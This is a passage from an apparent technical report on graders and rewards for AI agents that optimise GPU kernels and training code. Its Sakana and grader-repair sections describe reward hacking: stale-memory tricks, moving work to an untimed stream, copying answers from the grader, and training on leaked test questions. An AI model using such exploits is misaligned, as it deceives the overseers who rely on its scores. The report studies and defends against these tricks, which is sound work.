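For each of 100 tasks outside the training set, the researchers ran 16 sequences of eight kernels and kept the best. Kevin found a correct kernel on 82% of tasks, up from 56% before training, and its mean speedup over eager PyTorch rose from 0.53 to 1.10. A model trained on single attempts also reached 82% correct, but its mean speedup was 0.85, so practice with feedback mainly improved speed. An average sequence had a mean speedup of 0.40, and even the best of 16 beat PyTorch on only 43% of tasks. Engineers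 who use the model can also time several attempts and keep the best, but this multiplies the computing needed for each kernel.

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) put earlier kernels and their measured speeds into the prompt and trained the model to explain why one was faster before writing another. The average speedup on KernelBench was 3.12 times, but the median was 1.42 because a few very large gains raised the average. In one task, the reference code multiplied a matrix by another that was zero everywhere except on its diagonal. The model replaced the full multiplication with a scaling of each row, which ran 64 times faster. The improvement is real, but a production training system is less likely to contain such easy gains. Dai and colleagues also object that *CUDA-L1* trained and tested on the same tasks, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar kernels.

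Dai and colleagues' system is the strongest of these training efforts. They started with ByteDance's Seed1.6, which has 230 billion weights and uses 23 billion for each token. They built 6,000 tasks, many by having a language model combine up to five PyTorch operations, and removed any task whose code closely resembled one in KernelBench. During training, the agent could take up to 150 turns to write, compile, profile and revise its code. The first training run collapsed after 17 updates, which the team traced to how little kernel code the model had seen before. Training became stable after they first fine-tuned the model on successful attempts and prepared the network that estimates expected reward.

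| Model | Correct | Faster than torch.compile | Average speedup over torch.compile, correct kernels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6, before training | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 69.6% | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.2% | 66.4% | 1.46 |
| Trained on raw speedup | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
| Trained on four reward levels | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

The comparison models date from late 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the table is better evidence of how much training improved Seed1.6 than of how specialised models compare today. Training has improved smaller models too. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) trained a model with 14 billion weights to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming. On Level 2, 31.6% of the model's kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast as the PyTorch reference, compared with 28.6% for GPT-5.

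*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reported less favourable results. Models rarely beat automatic compilation on operations limited by arithmetic, such as large matrix multiplications. They did better at fusing operations limited by memory traffic, although that comparison was with eager PyTorch. Dai and colleagues tested a different, specialised model, so the results do not directly conflict. But they checked correctness on KernelBench's five random inputs, while Li and colleagues considered five too few and used 1,000.

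Timing also takes far more compute than running a typical unit test. To get a stable speedup, Li and colleagues gave each candidate its own GPU for 30 minutes, interleaved its runs with the reference's in random order and took a median. Dai and colleagues' training run had 150 updates with a batch of 1,024, so timing one final kernel per attempt for half an hour would have occupied their 128 GPUs for 25 days. They used shorter repeated measurements instead, and noise matters less when the reward has only four levels.

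### Searching against the same grader

A search can use a grader to find faster kernels without any training. A model with fixed weights proposes many versions, the grader scores them, and software puts the best ones into the next prompt. Because the weights do not change, what the search discovers does not carry over to the next task unless someone saves it.

*AlphaEvolve* describes a system of this kind that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models. One of its jobs was to improve the choice of tile sizes in an important matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. Engineers collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's real users needed. The search optimised speed on half of these shapes, and the other half tested whether the result generalised. The search changed only how the kernel divided the work, so it could not make the results mathematically wrong.

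The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The paper says the work took days instead of several months of engineering, although Google DeepMind (2025) put the earlier effort at weeks. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by 32%, starting from compiler-optimised code. This search tested candidates on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

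By May 2026 the system was a regular part of Google's infrastructure. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers routinely use it in designing the company's next generation of AI chips. It also took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, which had previously taken people months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models.

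Search suits a kernel that runs on thousands of chips, because the total time saved justifies a large one-time effort. It is less suitable when engineers need hundreds of different kernels. *CudaForge* (2025) reported that one earlier search system needed about six hours on an H100 GPU and $5 in model fees per kernel. At that rate, 250 kernels would need 1,500 GPU-hours, and a new chip could require repeating much of the work. With a trained model, the training effort is spread over all the kernels it later writes, including kernels for operations that nobody had thought of during training.

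Li and colleagues used KernelBench to compare evolutionary search with updating a model's weights. DeepSeek-R1 had a median speedup of 0.75 unaided and 1.17 with evolutionary search, while their trained model reached 1.42. But they had trained the model on the same tasks, so both methods had used the test tasks to improve their results. The comparison supports updating the weights as a way to find faster kernels for known tasks, but it doesn't show how much of the skill generalises to new ones.

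Strong general models have made search alone very effective. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench tasks, and its Level 1 kernels ran on average 1.56 times as fast as torch.compile's. The winners of a 2026 kernel-writing contest at MLSys, a machine learning systems conference, had a person steer an agent through writing, profiling and choosing what to try next. UW SyFI's *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (2026) describes the human work as shifting toward defining what "correct" and "fast" mean for a given target.

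### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI showed how badly that definition can fail. It announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a search system that translated PyTorch programs into CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programming, and evolved faster versions. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch (Import AI, 2025).

Users of the social network X ran the published kernels and found that one with a claimed 150-fold speedup was three times slower than the original. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, found a subtle error in the code. He also pointed out that Sakana's two benchmark runs had given wildly different results, which should have made the team "stop and think", according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, a repost of a TechCrunch report.

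Sakana acknowledged within days that the system had cheated. The system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels escape the correctness check. Such a flaw can arise because a GPU does not normally erase memory when a program releases it. If the grader computes the reference answer first, a kernel that computes nothing may receive the same memory and return the answer still stored there, passing the check with an extremely short running time.

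Sakana AI had also found other exploits. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* includes a statement in which the company apologised, said it had strengthened the grader and promised a revised paper. According to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia interview, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha said preliminary results pointed to real gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level".

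The revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), fits that estimate. A new version of the system averaged a 3.13x speedup on Levels 1 and 2 of KernelBench, but only 1.49x when tasks with exploitable flaws were excluded. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with false speedups of 50x to 120x. METR had earlier counted about 40 problematic tasks, including some with very small outputs. If every correct output is within 0.01 of zero and the grader tolerates errors of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

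The Sakana case involved no training, only a search that selected the highest scores, which were false. A false score in a search can waste effort and mislead people about one kernel, but in training it also makes the model more likely to use the same trick elsewhere. Li and colleagues ran into this problem early in their work. A GPU can run several queues of work, called streams, at once, and KernelBench timed only the main one. In 82 of 250 tasks, the model's code moved its work to another stream, so the timer stopped before the work was done, giving an apparent average speedup of 18 times.

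Researchers have since repaired the graders in several ways.

- **Timing.** Li and colleagues made the timer wait for every stream. They also required the output to be an ordinary array that already existed in memory, after finding code that returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check read it. Any speedup above 3 had to repeat on a second GPU.
- **Correctness.** Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the inputs and starting values and also tests the backward pass, the half of training that computes how to change the weights. *The FM Agent* (2025) cut KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001.
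- **Access.** Dai and colleagues locked the grading scripts so that the agent could not edit them, removed web search and blocked calls to PyTorch's ready-made operations. Access matters because a kernel can also take the answer from the grader, as OpenAI's o3 did in a case from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025).
- **Effort.** Some models rewrite a trivial operation and leave the slow one to PyTorch. *daVinci-kernel* (2026) adds a bonus equal to the share of running time spent in the model's own kernels, so replacing only the trivial part earns little.

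Most of these repairs were made after someone found an exploit, so a new grader may still have exploits that no one has found. Reviewing the code is a further check. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems in order to compare its system fairly with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. If a kernel gamed the task or merely called PyTorch, the reviewers rejected it and moved to the next fastest.

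### From a faster kernel to a faster training run

Even a real speedup affects only the part of a training run that uses the kernel. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computer engineering, gives the overall effect. If an operation takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If an operation accounts for 20% of the time in each training step, doubling its speed makes the step about 11% faster, because 1 / (0.8 + 0.1) is about 1.11. A second doubling adds only about 6%, and a third adds about 3%. If the operation took no time, the step would be only 25% faster than at the start.

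The law also explains why a 23% faster kernel saved Gemini only 1% of its training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. For this to shorten the whole run by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for roughly 5% of the original training time, so speeding up that kernel alone could never save more than about 5%.

Larger savings require improving many operations at once. If kernels that take 80% of a step all became 1.49 times as fast, the average in Sakana's corrected results, the step would be about 36% faster. A leading laboratory should expect less, because that average is a speedup over ordinary PyTorch, and experts have already worked on the laboratory's most important kernels. By the same formula, Klarna's doubled training speed must have come from changes to code that took at least half of the original training time.

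The remaining time in a training run goes to work such as moving data between chips, loading examples and recovering from hardware failures. Engineers can time these too, and after each improvement a profiler shows which part now takes the most time. An agent that optimises the whole training step can therefore move on when a kernel stops being the bottleneck, while an agent rewarded for one kernel's speed still gets reward for making that kernel faster.

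## Lower loss and higher benchmark scores: reward from trained models

Skipping part of the calculation can make each training step faster but produce a worse model, because the model may learn less from each step. A grader can catch this only by measuring the trained model. In the tasks below, an agent writes or edits a program that trains a model, and the reward depends on how good that model is. The model's quality is closer to what an AI laboratory wants than a passed test or a fast kernel, but measurements of it are much noisier.

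### Loss and held-out data

A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A loss of 3.28 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−3.28, or about 3.8%. Researchers also report perplexity, which is e^L, or about 26.6 here. To compare models that split text into tokens differently, they use bits per byte, which measures the loss per byte of text.

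A model can reach a low loss on its training text by memorising it, so researchers measure loss on text held out of training. They usually divide their data into three parts. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to make decisions, such as which of two learning rates to keep, and save the test set for a final measurement. Benchmark questions need the same division when an agent trains a model to answer them.

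### Reaching a fixed loss sooner

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small GPT-2-type model to a set quality in the shortest time. Each record comes with its training script, so the records document a series of known improvements, from new algorithms to better use of the hardware. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns this series into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent gets the script of one record and tries to reproduce the speedup of the next, either without hints or with hints that range from pseudocode to a description in the style of a research paper.

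*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that even with detailed hints, the best of the 2025 agents recovered only 46% of the human speedup. If a human record had cut training from ten minutes to eight, for example, an agent that recovered half of the speedup would cut it to nine minutes.

OpenAI now uses a more open version of the task to test its models before release. The agent gets one H100 GPU and a working training script, and it may change anything that helps the model reach a target perplexity sooner. The reward is the share of the original time that it saves:

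$$\text{reward} = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{t_{\text{baseline}} - t_{\text{trial}}}{t_{\text{baseline}}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. Under this formula, halving the training time earns 50%, and halving it again adds only 25 percentage points, although the second halving is probably harder. OpenAI reported in its July 2026 system card that GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially better on this task than GPT-5.5, and in its September card that GPT-6 Astra did better still. The company adds that success with such a small training setup does not show that a model could design and operate a training run at the scale of its leading models.

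Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, applies the same idea to a codebase that skilled people had already tuned. The agent edits one file of nanochat, Karpathy's program for training small language models. Each experiment trains a model for five minutes and then measures its bits per byte on validation text. The time limit and the evaluation are in a separate file that the agent is not supposed to change. The agent keeps changes that lower the score and goes on to try others. Like AlphaEvolve's work on kernels, this process searches for better code without training the agent.

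The newsletter *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the agent ran some 700 experiments in about two days and found 20 improvements. The experiments used a 12-layer model. According to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, the changes also worked together on a 24-layer model, where they cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Fortune (2026) gives the same 11% saving and notes that the larger model was still fairly small. The average saving was about 0.6% per change.

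Other users also reported gains. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% improvement after 37 overnight experiments on internal company data, so outsiders cannot check the result. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha describes a 10.5-hour session that lowered bits per byte by 2.82%. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text that the model processes before each update. A smaller batch allows more updates in five minutes, so this gain may depend on the time limit and the GPU. The agent also found that part of the network had no regularisation, a standard protection against overfitting. The maintainers had missed this for months. It looks more like an oversight, and finding such oversights could help a laboratory at any scale.

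### Winning data competitions

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Organisers publish a dataset and a prediction task, and competitors submit predictions for examples whose answers only the organisers have. A leaderboard ranks the submissions, and the best earn medals.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 of these competitions. Engineers chose them by hand from 586 candidates, according to *AutoMLGen* (2025), and they cover text, images, signals and tables. The benchmark's grader needed test answers, so its makers divided the data into new training and test sets. An agent has 24 hours to prepare the data, choose and train a model, and write its predictions to a file. Grading code scores the file, and the original leaderboard shows whether that score would have won a medal.

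The best system in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, reached at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. Rank and colleagues note that later systems with more elaborate scaffolds raised the share to as much as 47%.

*MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the format for training. It has more than 200 Kaggle challenges and gives the agent feedback after each step, so that the agent can debug and improve its solution before the final score. It supports both imitation of recorded attempts and reinforcement learning. In tests, eight leading models improved their solutions over successive attempts but had trouble with long solutions and complex errors.

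By July 2026, OpenAI had replaced the MLE-bench tasks that were too easy or not very informative. The revised version has 72 problems, some from competitions held in 2025 and 2026, and no longer relies on medals. Instead, OpenAI uses extra compute to produce a set of strong solutions for each problem, then ranks a model's ordinary solution against them. OpenAI describes this version as closer to saturation than the original but more informative.

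Rank also puts the competitions on a common scale. Their raw scores can't be meaningfully averaged, because one competition may measure accuracy and another the error of a price forecast. However, rank doesn't show how large the differences between solutions are. Near the top of a crowded competition, a tiny improvement in predictions can move a solution up many places, and some of that movement is luck.

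### Improving a base model by further training

A base model has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions or answer in a requested format. Developers teach it both skills in post-training, using worked examples and reinforcement learning. PostTrainBench tests whether an agent can do this work. The agent gets one of four small base models, one of seven target benchmarks, an H100 GPU, internet access and ten hours, but no starter code or training data.

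The grader runs the finished model on the target benchmark. A language model checks the agent's code for signs of cheating, such as training on the test questions or submitting a different model, and flagged runs get the base model's score. The overall score is a weighted average over all 28 combinations. Each benchmark's weight is inversely proportional to the gap in scores between the base models and their developers' own post-trained versions. A point on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, therefore counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL, a test of whether a model calls software functions correctly.

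In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions for the HumanEval benchmark. It gathered about 203,000 examples and filtered out those that contained functions from the benchmark. The first training run was 38% complete when it timed out after almost six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and added a missing configuration file, and the trained model scored 28.7%. A final training run with 30,000 examples brought the score, which had started at zero, to 37.3%. The whole attempt took 104 turns and more than nine hours. As a rollout in outcome-based training, it would receive a single numerical reward.

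The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The base models score 7.5% without training, and the developers' own versions score 51.1%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports more recent results, from November, on a version of the benchmark with stronger protection against cheating. TrainExplorer itself is a scaffold that runs GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

| Benchmark | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Developers' versions |
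|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.8% | 26.4% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5% | 75.9% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4% | 41.0% | 69.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5% | 18.8% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
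| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8% | 24.7% | 64.0% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

The early gains were less impressive than they look, because base models often have the right answer but write it in the wrong form. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raises their average score from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% mainly by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Scores from late 2026 are above that level. The comparison probably understates what agents can do now, because it leaves out GPT-6 Astra and the Claude Fable models.

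Agents beat the developers' versions on function calling, but the comparison favours the agents because each has ten hours to improve a single score, while a developer has to produce one model that does many things well. The developers used far more computing, so the result still shows that agents can do narrow post-training efficiently. Agents remain far behind on competition mathematics, where fixing the format is not enough.

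TrainExplorer's scaffold addresses two weaknesses in how agents experiment. Agents tend to stay with the first method they try, usually imitation of worked examples, so the scaffold starts with a library of more than 300 papers and proposes several strategies. Agents also change several things at once, such as adding examples with written-out reasoning while packing the training text more tightly, and then can't tell which change helped, so the scaffold changes one component at a time. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in an ordinary scaffold and 39.0% in TrainExplorer's. In tests on one of the four base models, removing the library lowered the score from 37.8% to 32.5%, and removing the one-change-at-a-time rule lowered it to 34.2%.

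### Teaching a model to post-train other models

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the agent itself, whereas a better scaffold leaves the agent's weights unchanged. Their pipeline searched three years of papers from seven conferences and an existing evaluation platform for datasets that could serve as targets. It found 547 candidates, of which 315 ran and 281 passed the final filters. One filter removed tasks with unstable graders, including language models that gave very different verdicts on the same answers.

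Frontier models then attempted the tasks, with a limit of five hours per attempt. The team discarded attempts whose final model was no better than the base model, and attempts that showed bad habits, such as trying one recipe after another without looking at the failures. They kept 324 attempts and trained two smaller models to imitate them. This was not reinforcement learning, because the team used the measured results only to choose which attempts to copy.

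Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the larger of the two, rose from 13.1% to 30.0% on PostTrainBench, slightly above the 27.8% that GPT-5.5 scored in the same setup. Much of the improvement was in reliability. Before training, the model completed at least one valid training run in 15 of the 28 combinations and ended with a better model in 11. Afterwards, it completed at least one valid run in all 28 and ended with a better model in 26. The skill carried over from the practice tasks to the benchmark, although the tasks in both have the same general form.

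Competition mathematics again shows the limits of the method. The collection had many hard mathematics tasks, but attempts at them rarely produced a measurable gain, so the filter removed them and the model had little to learn from. The model still scored zero on AIME in a shorter version of the benchmark. Reinforcement learning would face the same problem whenever every attempt in a group failed.

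### Why this reward is noisier than a test suite

Running the same patch through the same tests twice almost always gives the same result, but two runs of the same training script usually end with slightly different losses. The runs may use different random seeds, the numbers that start the random-number generator and so determine the model's initial weights and the order of its training data. GPUs may also add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences grow over thousands of updates.

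Suppose that these effects give the final loss a standard deviation of 0.002 from run to run, and that an agent's change lowers the true average loss by 0.001. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain (a power of 80%) with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of runs needed for each version of the script is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 2 \times 7.84 \times \left(\frac{0.002}{0.001}\right)^2 \approx 63$$

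where σ is the standard deviation and δ the true gain. Confirming this one change would take 126 training runs. The number falls with the square of the gain, so a gain of 0.002 needs 16 runs per version, a gain of 0.004 needs four, and a single run of each is enough for a gain of 0.01. These figures assume that the researcher already knows the standard deviation.

Training an agent does not require that much certainty about each change. Seed noise is as likely to help a bad script as a good one, so it averages out over many rollouts, but it makes learning much slower. Suppose half the attempts in a large group contain the 0.001 improvement and half do not. Without noise, the group-relative formula would give them advantages of +1 and −1. With noise, the average advantages shrink to about +0.24 and −0.24, and random variation hides them in any single group. The model would need about 17 times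 as many rollouts to get an equally clear signal. If one script with the improvement and one without it were each run once, the better script would get the worse score 36% of the time.

Benchmark scores have another source of noise because a benchmark is only a sample of possible questions. Gao and colleagues capped each task at 300 examples to keep grading fast. At that size, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points for a model that answers half the questions correctly. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

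The variation between agents' runs is much larger. On function calling, GPT-5.2's runs in the first PostTrainBench results averaged 52.5% with a standard deviation of 40.8 points. Most of this variation probably comes from the agents' choices rather than seed noise, since an agent that chose suitable data and fixed the output format would score far higher than one that did neither. Reinforcement learning depends on such differences between runs. A researcher would have to rerun each agent's finished script with new seeds to find out how much of the variation is luck.

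Few studies of post-training agents can run many repeats, so small differences between methods may not be reliable. Gao and colleagues found that using both filters gave 53.3% on the short version of PostTrainBench, compared with 30.7% for the filter on bad habits alone and 26.1% for the filter on results alone. Three of the short version's 12 tasks, all on function calling, account for more than half of the gap between 53.3% and 30.7%.

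### Designing the reward around the noise

Running the old and new scripts with the same seeds can reduce the number of runs needed, because some of the random variation cancels when the grader subtracts one loss from the other. If the paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, the example needs 32 runs per version instead of 63. The method works best for small changes. A new batch size alters which examples the model sees in each update, which may remove most of the correlation. If the agent knows the seeds in advance, it can tune its script to those seeds, so the grader should choose them after the agent has submitted its work.

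A grader can also reward only gains above a threshold. If it runs each script once and requires an improvement of at least 0.005, a useless change earns the reward about 4% of the time. But a real gain of 0.001 passes only about 8% of the time, so the threshold filters out most small improvements along with the lucky results. Speed tasks have a built-in threshold, because a script must reach the target loss to count. A script whose average loss is 0.002 above the target will still reach it in about 16% of runs, so an agent that can try four times will succeed about half the time.

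Tasks with larger effects avoid much of the problem. Gao and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5-mini outscored a small base model on it by at least 10 points, well above the sampling error of 300 questions. However, large gains are easiest to find where the starting point is poor, as with a base model that answers in the wrong format, and a leading laboratory needs that kind of work least. Experts have spent years improving its training code, so the remaining gains are more likely to resemble the 0.6% steps of autoresearch, for which the reward is less clear.

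Small gains are hard to measure without repeated runs. Averaging four runs halves the noise but takes four times the computing, which is a serious problem when one run lasts hours. A grader can save some computing by running every script once and repeating only the promising ones. It should then base the reward on the new runs alone, because some scripts will have looked promising partly through luck in the first run.

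### Why the grader needs data the agent never sees

The same luck misleads an agent that chooses among its own experiments. Suppose it tries 100 changes, none of which has any effect, and the validation loss has a standard deviation of 0.002. The best of the 100 will on average look 0.005 better than the typical run, five times the real gain in the earlier example. The agent has overfit to the validation set even though the model never trained on it, because picking the best of so many runs by their validation loss makes the winning score too optimistic.

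Autoresearch can make this error because it runs hundreds of experiments against one validation score. If an agent keeps a change whenever the score beats the previous best, 700 useless changes would produce about six apparent improvements by chance. Karpathy's agent found about 20, so luck alone probably doesn't explain them all, but a few may still be worthless. The test on the larger model is better evidence because the agent had not used that model to choose the changes. It supports the 11% total but doesn't show that each of the 20 changes contributed.

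If an agent delivers a trained model, as in PostTrainBench, a model that came out slightly better by luck is still better, provided that it also does well on new questions. But if the agent delivers a training script, the next person who uses the script doesn't benefit from the luck of one run.

Kaggle deals with this problem by splitting the hidden answers. Competitors see their score on one part during the competition, and the other part decides the final ranking. Some who tuned their predictions to the visible score then fall many places. OpenAI's revised MLE-bench lets an agent see its score on the test set up to three times. This gives the agent useful feedback and leaves little room for choosing a submission that scores well by chance, but the score now comes from data that influenced the agent's choices.

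PostTrainBench has weaker protection. In the Gemma run, the agent checked its models on 150 samples from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems and also decided the final score. OpenAI found that when its models reasoned for longer on the short version of PostTrainBench, they sometimes optimised too narrowly for the evaluation and got worse results. Gao and colleagues saw a related pattern when an agent measured progress on a small subset of the questions. Once the subset score stopped rising, further tuning could favour those questions over the rest, and the best attempts went back to measuring progress on the full set.

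As in software repair, an agent with internet access may also find the answers online. An online copy of the function-calling benchmark has a subset labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. Telling agents not to use test data did not reliably prevent this. Newly collected or private questions are safer if the grader runs them on a separate computer after the agent has finished.

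Even when test questions are private, reinforcement learning can slowly leak information about them into the model. If a model practises on the same task in hundreds of rollouts, each reward reveals a little about that task's hidden test set, and the updates can favour choices that happen to suit its questions. Researchers therefore need to hold back whole tasks as well as test questions, and measure the trained agent on datasets that never contributed to its reward.

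## Training on experiments that take minutes or days

A test suite can grade a patch in seconds on an ordinary processor. A training script takes longer to grade because it must first train a model. An agent that tries ten versions of a script trains ten models in one rollout, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of rollouts.

### What the rollouts cost

The computing that the experiments need in one training run is roughly

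$$\text{GPU-hours} = U \times R \times E \times t \times g$$

where *U* is the number of updates, *R* the rollouts per update, *E* the number of times each rollout runs a script, *t* the hours per run and *g* the GPUs that each run uses.

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 196 seconds per script on 60 competitions from MLE-bench. The paper's own training used 100 updates, each with 16 tasks, four rollouts per task and up to 20 turns per rollout. If every rollout used all 20 turns and each turn ran a 196-second script on one GPU, the scripts would take about 7,000 GPU-hours. Running a ten-second test suite as many times would take about 360 hours on ordinary processors.

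The table gives figures for the same 6,400 rollouts with experiments of other lengths, at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The last column assumes unlimited GPUs, but each update still waits for its rollouts to finish. The figures exclude the compute for the language model itself.

| Experiments in each rollout | GPU-hours | Cost | Shortest time for 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 runs of 14 seconds, one GPU | 500 | $1,000 | 8 hours |
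| 20 runs of 196 seconds, one GPU | 7,000 | $14,000 | 4.5 days |
| One ten-hour attempt, one GPU | 64,000 | $128,000 | 42 days |
| One day-long run, eight GPUs | 1.2 million | $2.5 million | 100 days |

Zhou and colleagues call this kind of training infeasible on the original competitions. But $14,000 is a small sum for a large AI company, so when experiments take a few minutes, the cost is mainly an obstacle for academic teams. When experiments take days, waiting time is the harder limit, because extra GPUs let more rollouts run in parallel but do not make any single experiment finish sooner.

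Experiments also vary in length much more than tests do. A logistic regression may finish training in a second and a neural network in an hour. *WAR* (2026) describes how a few long rollouts leave many workers idle when an update has to wait for every rollout to finish. If each of 64 workers runs one rollout, and 63 rollouts take ten minutes while the other takes five hours, the workers are busy about 5% of the time on average. *QwenGyre* (2026) reports the same problem in software tasks with hundreds of dependent steps.

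Reward is also scarce, because a script gets a score only if every step works. It has to import its packages, load the data, define a model, train it and save predictions in the right format. A script that trains a good model but saves the predictions in the wrong folder gets no more reward than one that crashes on its first line. If a small language model gets each of seven such steps right 80% of the time, only 21% of its scripts get a score.

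### Correcting the bias towards fast programs

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, addressed both uneven running times and scarce reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion weights, on competitions from MLE-bench. In each attempt, the model wrote a short plan and a complete program, a sandbox ran the program, and the benchmark's grader scored the predictions. Half of the prompts were requests to improve an earlier solution instead of writing a new one. They updated the model with proximal policy optimisation on batches of 128 attempts. To keep workers busy, the system started more programs than it needed and updated the model as soon as enough of them had finished.

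Without further changes, this kind of training gradually led the model to favor programs that finish very quickly. In one competition, the task was to predict which requests for a free pizza on an internet forum succeeded. The model settled on a logistic regression that took less than a second and scored 0.64, although a slower random forest scored 0.65. The difference in score is small here, but the same bias would matter more on problems that need long training.

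Let π(x) be the probability that the model writes program *x*, Δt its running time and *A* its advantage. Yang and colleagues assume that in a period *T* the system collects about

$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

finished attempts with *x*. Each attempt changes the weights in the direction that makes *x* more likely, in proportion to its advantage, so the total contribution is

$$G_x = \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\,A_x$$

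A program that runs ten times as long therefore has a tenth of the influence. Multiplying each attempt's contribution by its running time cancels the Δt in the denominator and gives the duration-aware gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta t \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)\big]$$

where *a* is the program and *s* the prompt.

Suppose the model writes a one-second program a quarter of the time and a 100-second program a quarter of the time, and its other programs fail. The fast program has an advantage of +1 and the slow one, which is better, has +2. In 400 seconds the system collects 100 fast attempts and one slow attempt. They contribute 100 × 1 = 100 and 1 × 2 = 2 to the update, which therefore favours the worse program by 50 to 1. Weighting each attempt by its duration in seconds changes the contributions to 100 × 1 × 1 = 100 and 1 × 100 × 2 = 200, so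 the better program gets twice the weight, in proportion to its advantage.

The correction makes the updates noisier because the single slow attempt now counts as much as all 100 fast ones together, so one lucky result can dominate an update. By the usual formula for effective sample size, these 101 attempts carry about as much information as four equally weighted ones. Yang and colleagues divide the running times by the batch average, which limits the size of each update but does not correct this imbalance.

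The correction is also exact only if finished attempts become rarer in proportion to their running time. If each worker wrote a new program whenever it finished the last, the fast and slow programs would finish equally often over a long period, and weighting by time would favour the slow one a hundredfold. If the system instead discarded whatever was still running when the batch was full, the slowest programs might never appear in a batch, and weighting could not correct for their absence.

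With the correction, the best solutions scored a modest 3.85% higher on average than with ordinary proximal policy optimisation. In one comparison, the model found a slower gradient-boosting program that scored 0.67, whereas ordinary training produced a linear model that scored 0.62. Running times still fell during training, which Yang and colleagues attribute to good programs often being fast.

### Partial credit for programs that crash

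To reward unfinished work, Yang and colleagues have a second copy of the original Qwen model insert up to seven print statements into each program before it runs. Each statement comes after the code for one step and prints a phrase such as "loaded data" or "trained model". The grader searches the output for these phrases. A program that fails completely gets −10, and each phrase found adds 0.1, so a program that crashes while saving its predictions can get about −9.3. A valid submission gets its competition score instead, usually between −1 and 1.

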